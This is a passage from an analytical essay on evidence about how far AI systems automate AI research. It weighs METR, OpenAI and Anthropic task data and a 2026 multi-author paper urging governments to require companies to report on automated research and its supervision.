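The 26 per cent figure is more useful because it counts completed work. In Aghion and colleagues' model, with a σ of 0.5 between research tasks, machines that do 26 per cent of the tasks can raise research output at most 1.8-fold, however fast they are. Most of a fourfold or tenfold productivity gain would therefore have to come from AI helping people with the other three-quarters of tasks. This fits METR's finding that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, although METR saw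 signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

If the share keeps rising at close to its recent pace, the ceiling will rise much faster. But the last tasks may be the hardest to automate, and five months of growth from a very low starting point is a poor basis for extrapolation.

Naam emphasises how much supervision AI still needs. He points to a chart from Anthropic in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of research and development tasks but completes none entirely on its own. The chart is compatible with the 26 per cent figure if high-level supervision counts as human involvement.

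His best evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of only about 15 minutes, and July's result was similar to the average for the whole period. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had the same 80 per cent success rate on three-hour tasks, using METR's own coding tasks.

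As Naam accepts, the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. OpenAI's researchers may also step in when a model could have recovered from its mistake. Still, the records come from real research, which METR's coding tasks only approximate, and they suggest that long projects remain difficult. An AI that completed each step without help 86 per cent of the time would finish a 20-step project unaided only about 5 per cent of the time.

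Other tests show a similar contrast between well-defined problems and open-ended work. In companies' reports on their models, summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, AI usually beats people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but does poorly on complex debugging. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

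AI has also improved at choosing what to do next in research. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. Chan and colleagues also mention an AI system that found better solutions than people to a problem in AI safety research, and another that produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. These results are impressive, but they come from single decisions and single projects, so they don't show whether AI can combine many ideas, which is the skill Lambert emphasises.

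According to McCandlish's summary, METR concludes that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. People therefore still do some essential work at a company where progress has probably doubled in speed. If that work can't be automated, the feedback loop will weaken as AI takes over the rest of the work.

### A joint judgement and the missing data

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. They take seriously the possibility that AI companies will fully automate their research within a few years. Chan's coauthors come from universities, policy groups and AI companies, and include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

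The range of people behind this judgement makes it notable, but the paper cites Cunningham and colleagues for it, so it does not independently confirm the calibration. The paper also appeared before METR's assessment, which strengthens the case that newer systems have brought larger gains but does not show that those gains are large enough.

Chan and colleagues think diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but they find mixed evidence on whether compute would be an obstacle. They have no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would hold progress back, and no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

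They therefore want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard measurements, which largely match the data that Cunningham and colleagues ask for. Companies would also describe how they supervise AI systems used in important research decisions, and report incidents involving those systems.

Chan and colleagues propose sending these reports to governments and outside auditors, which would partly address Anthropic's objection to publishing commercially sensitive evidence. With spending data, the calibration would no longer have to assume that research effort triples each year. It would still lack its most uncertain number, which is how much each improvement in AI increases research effort, unless companies also ran the randomised trials that Cunningham and colleagues propose.
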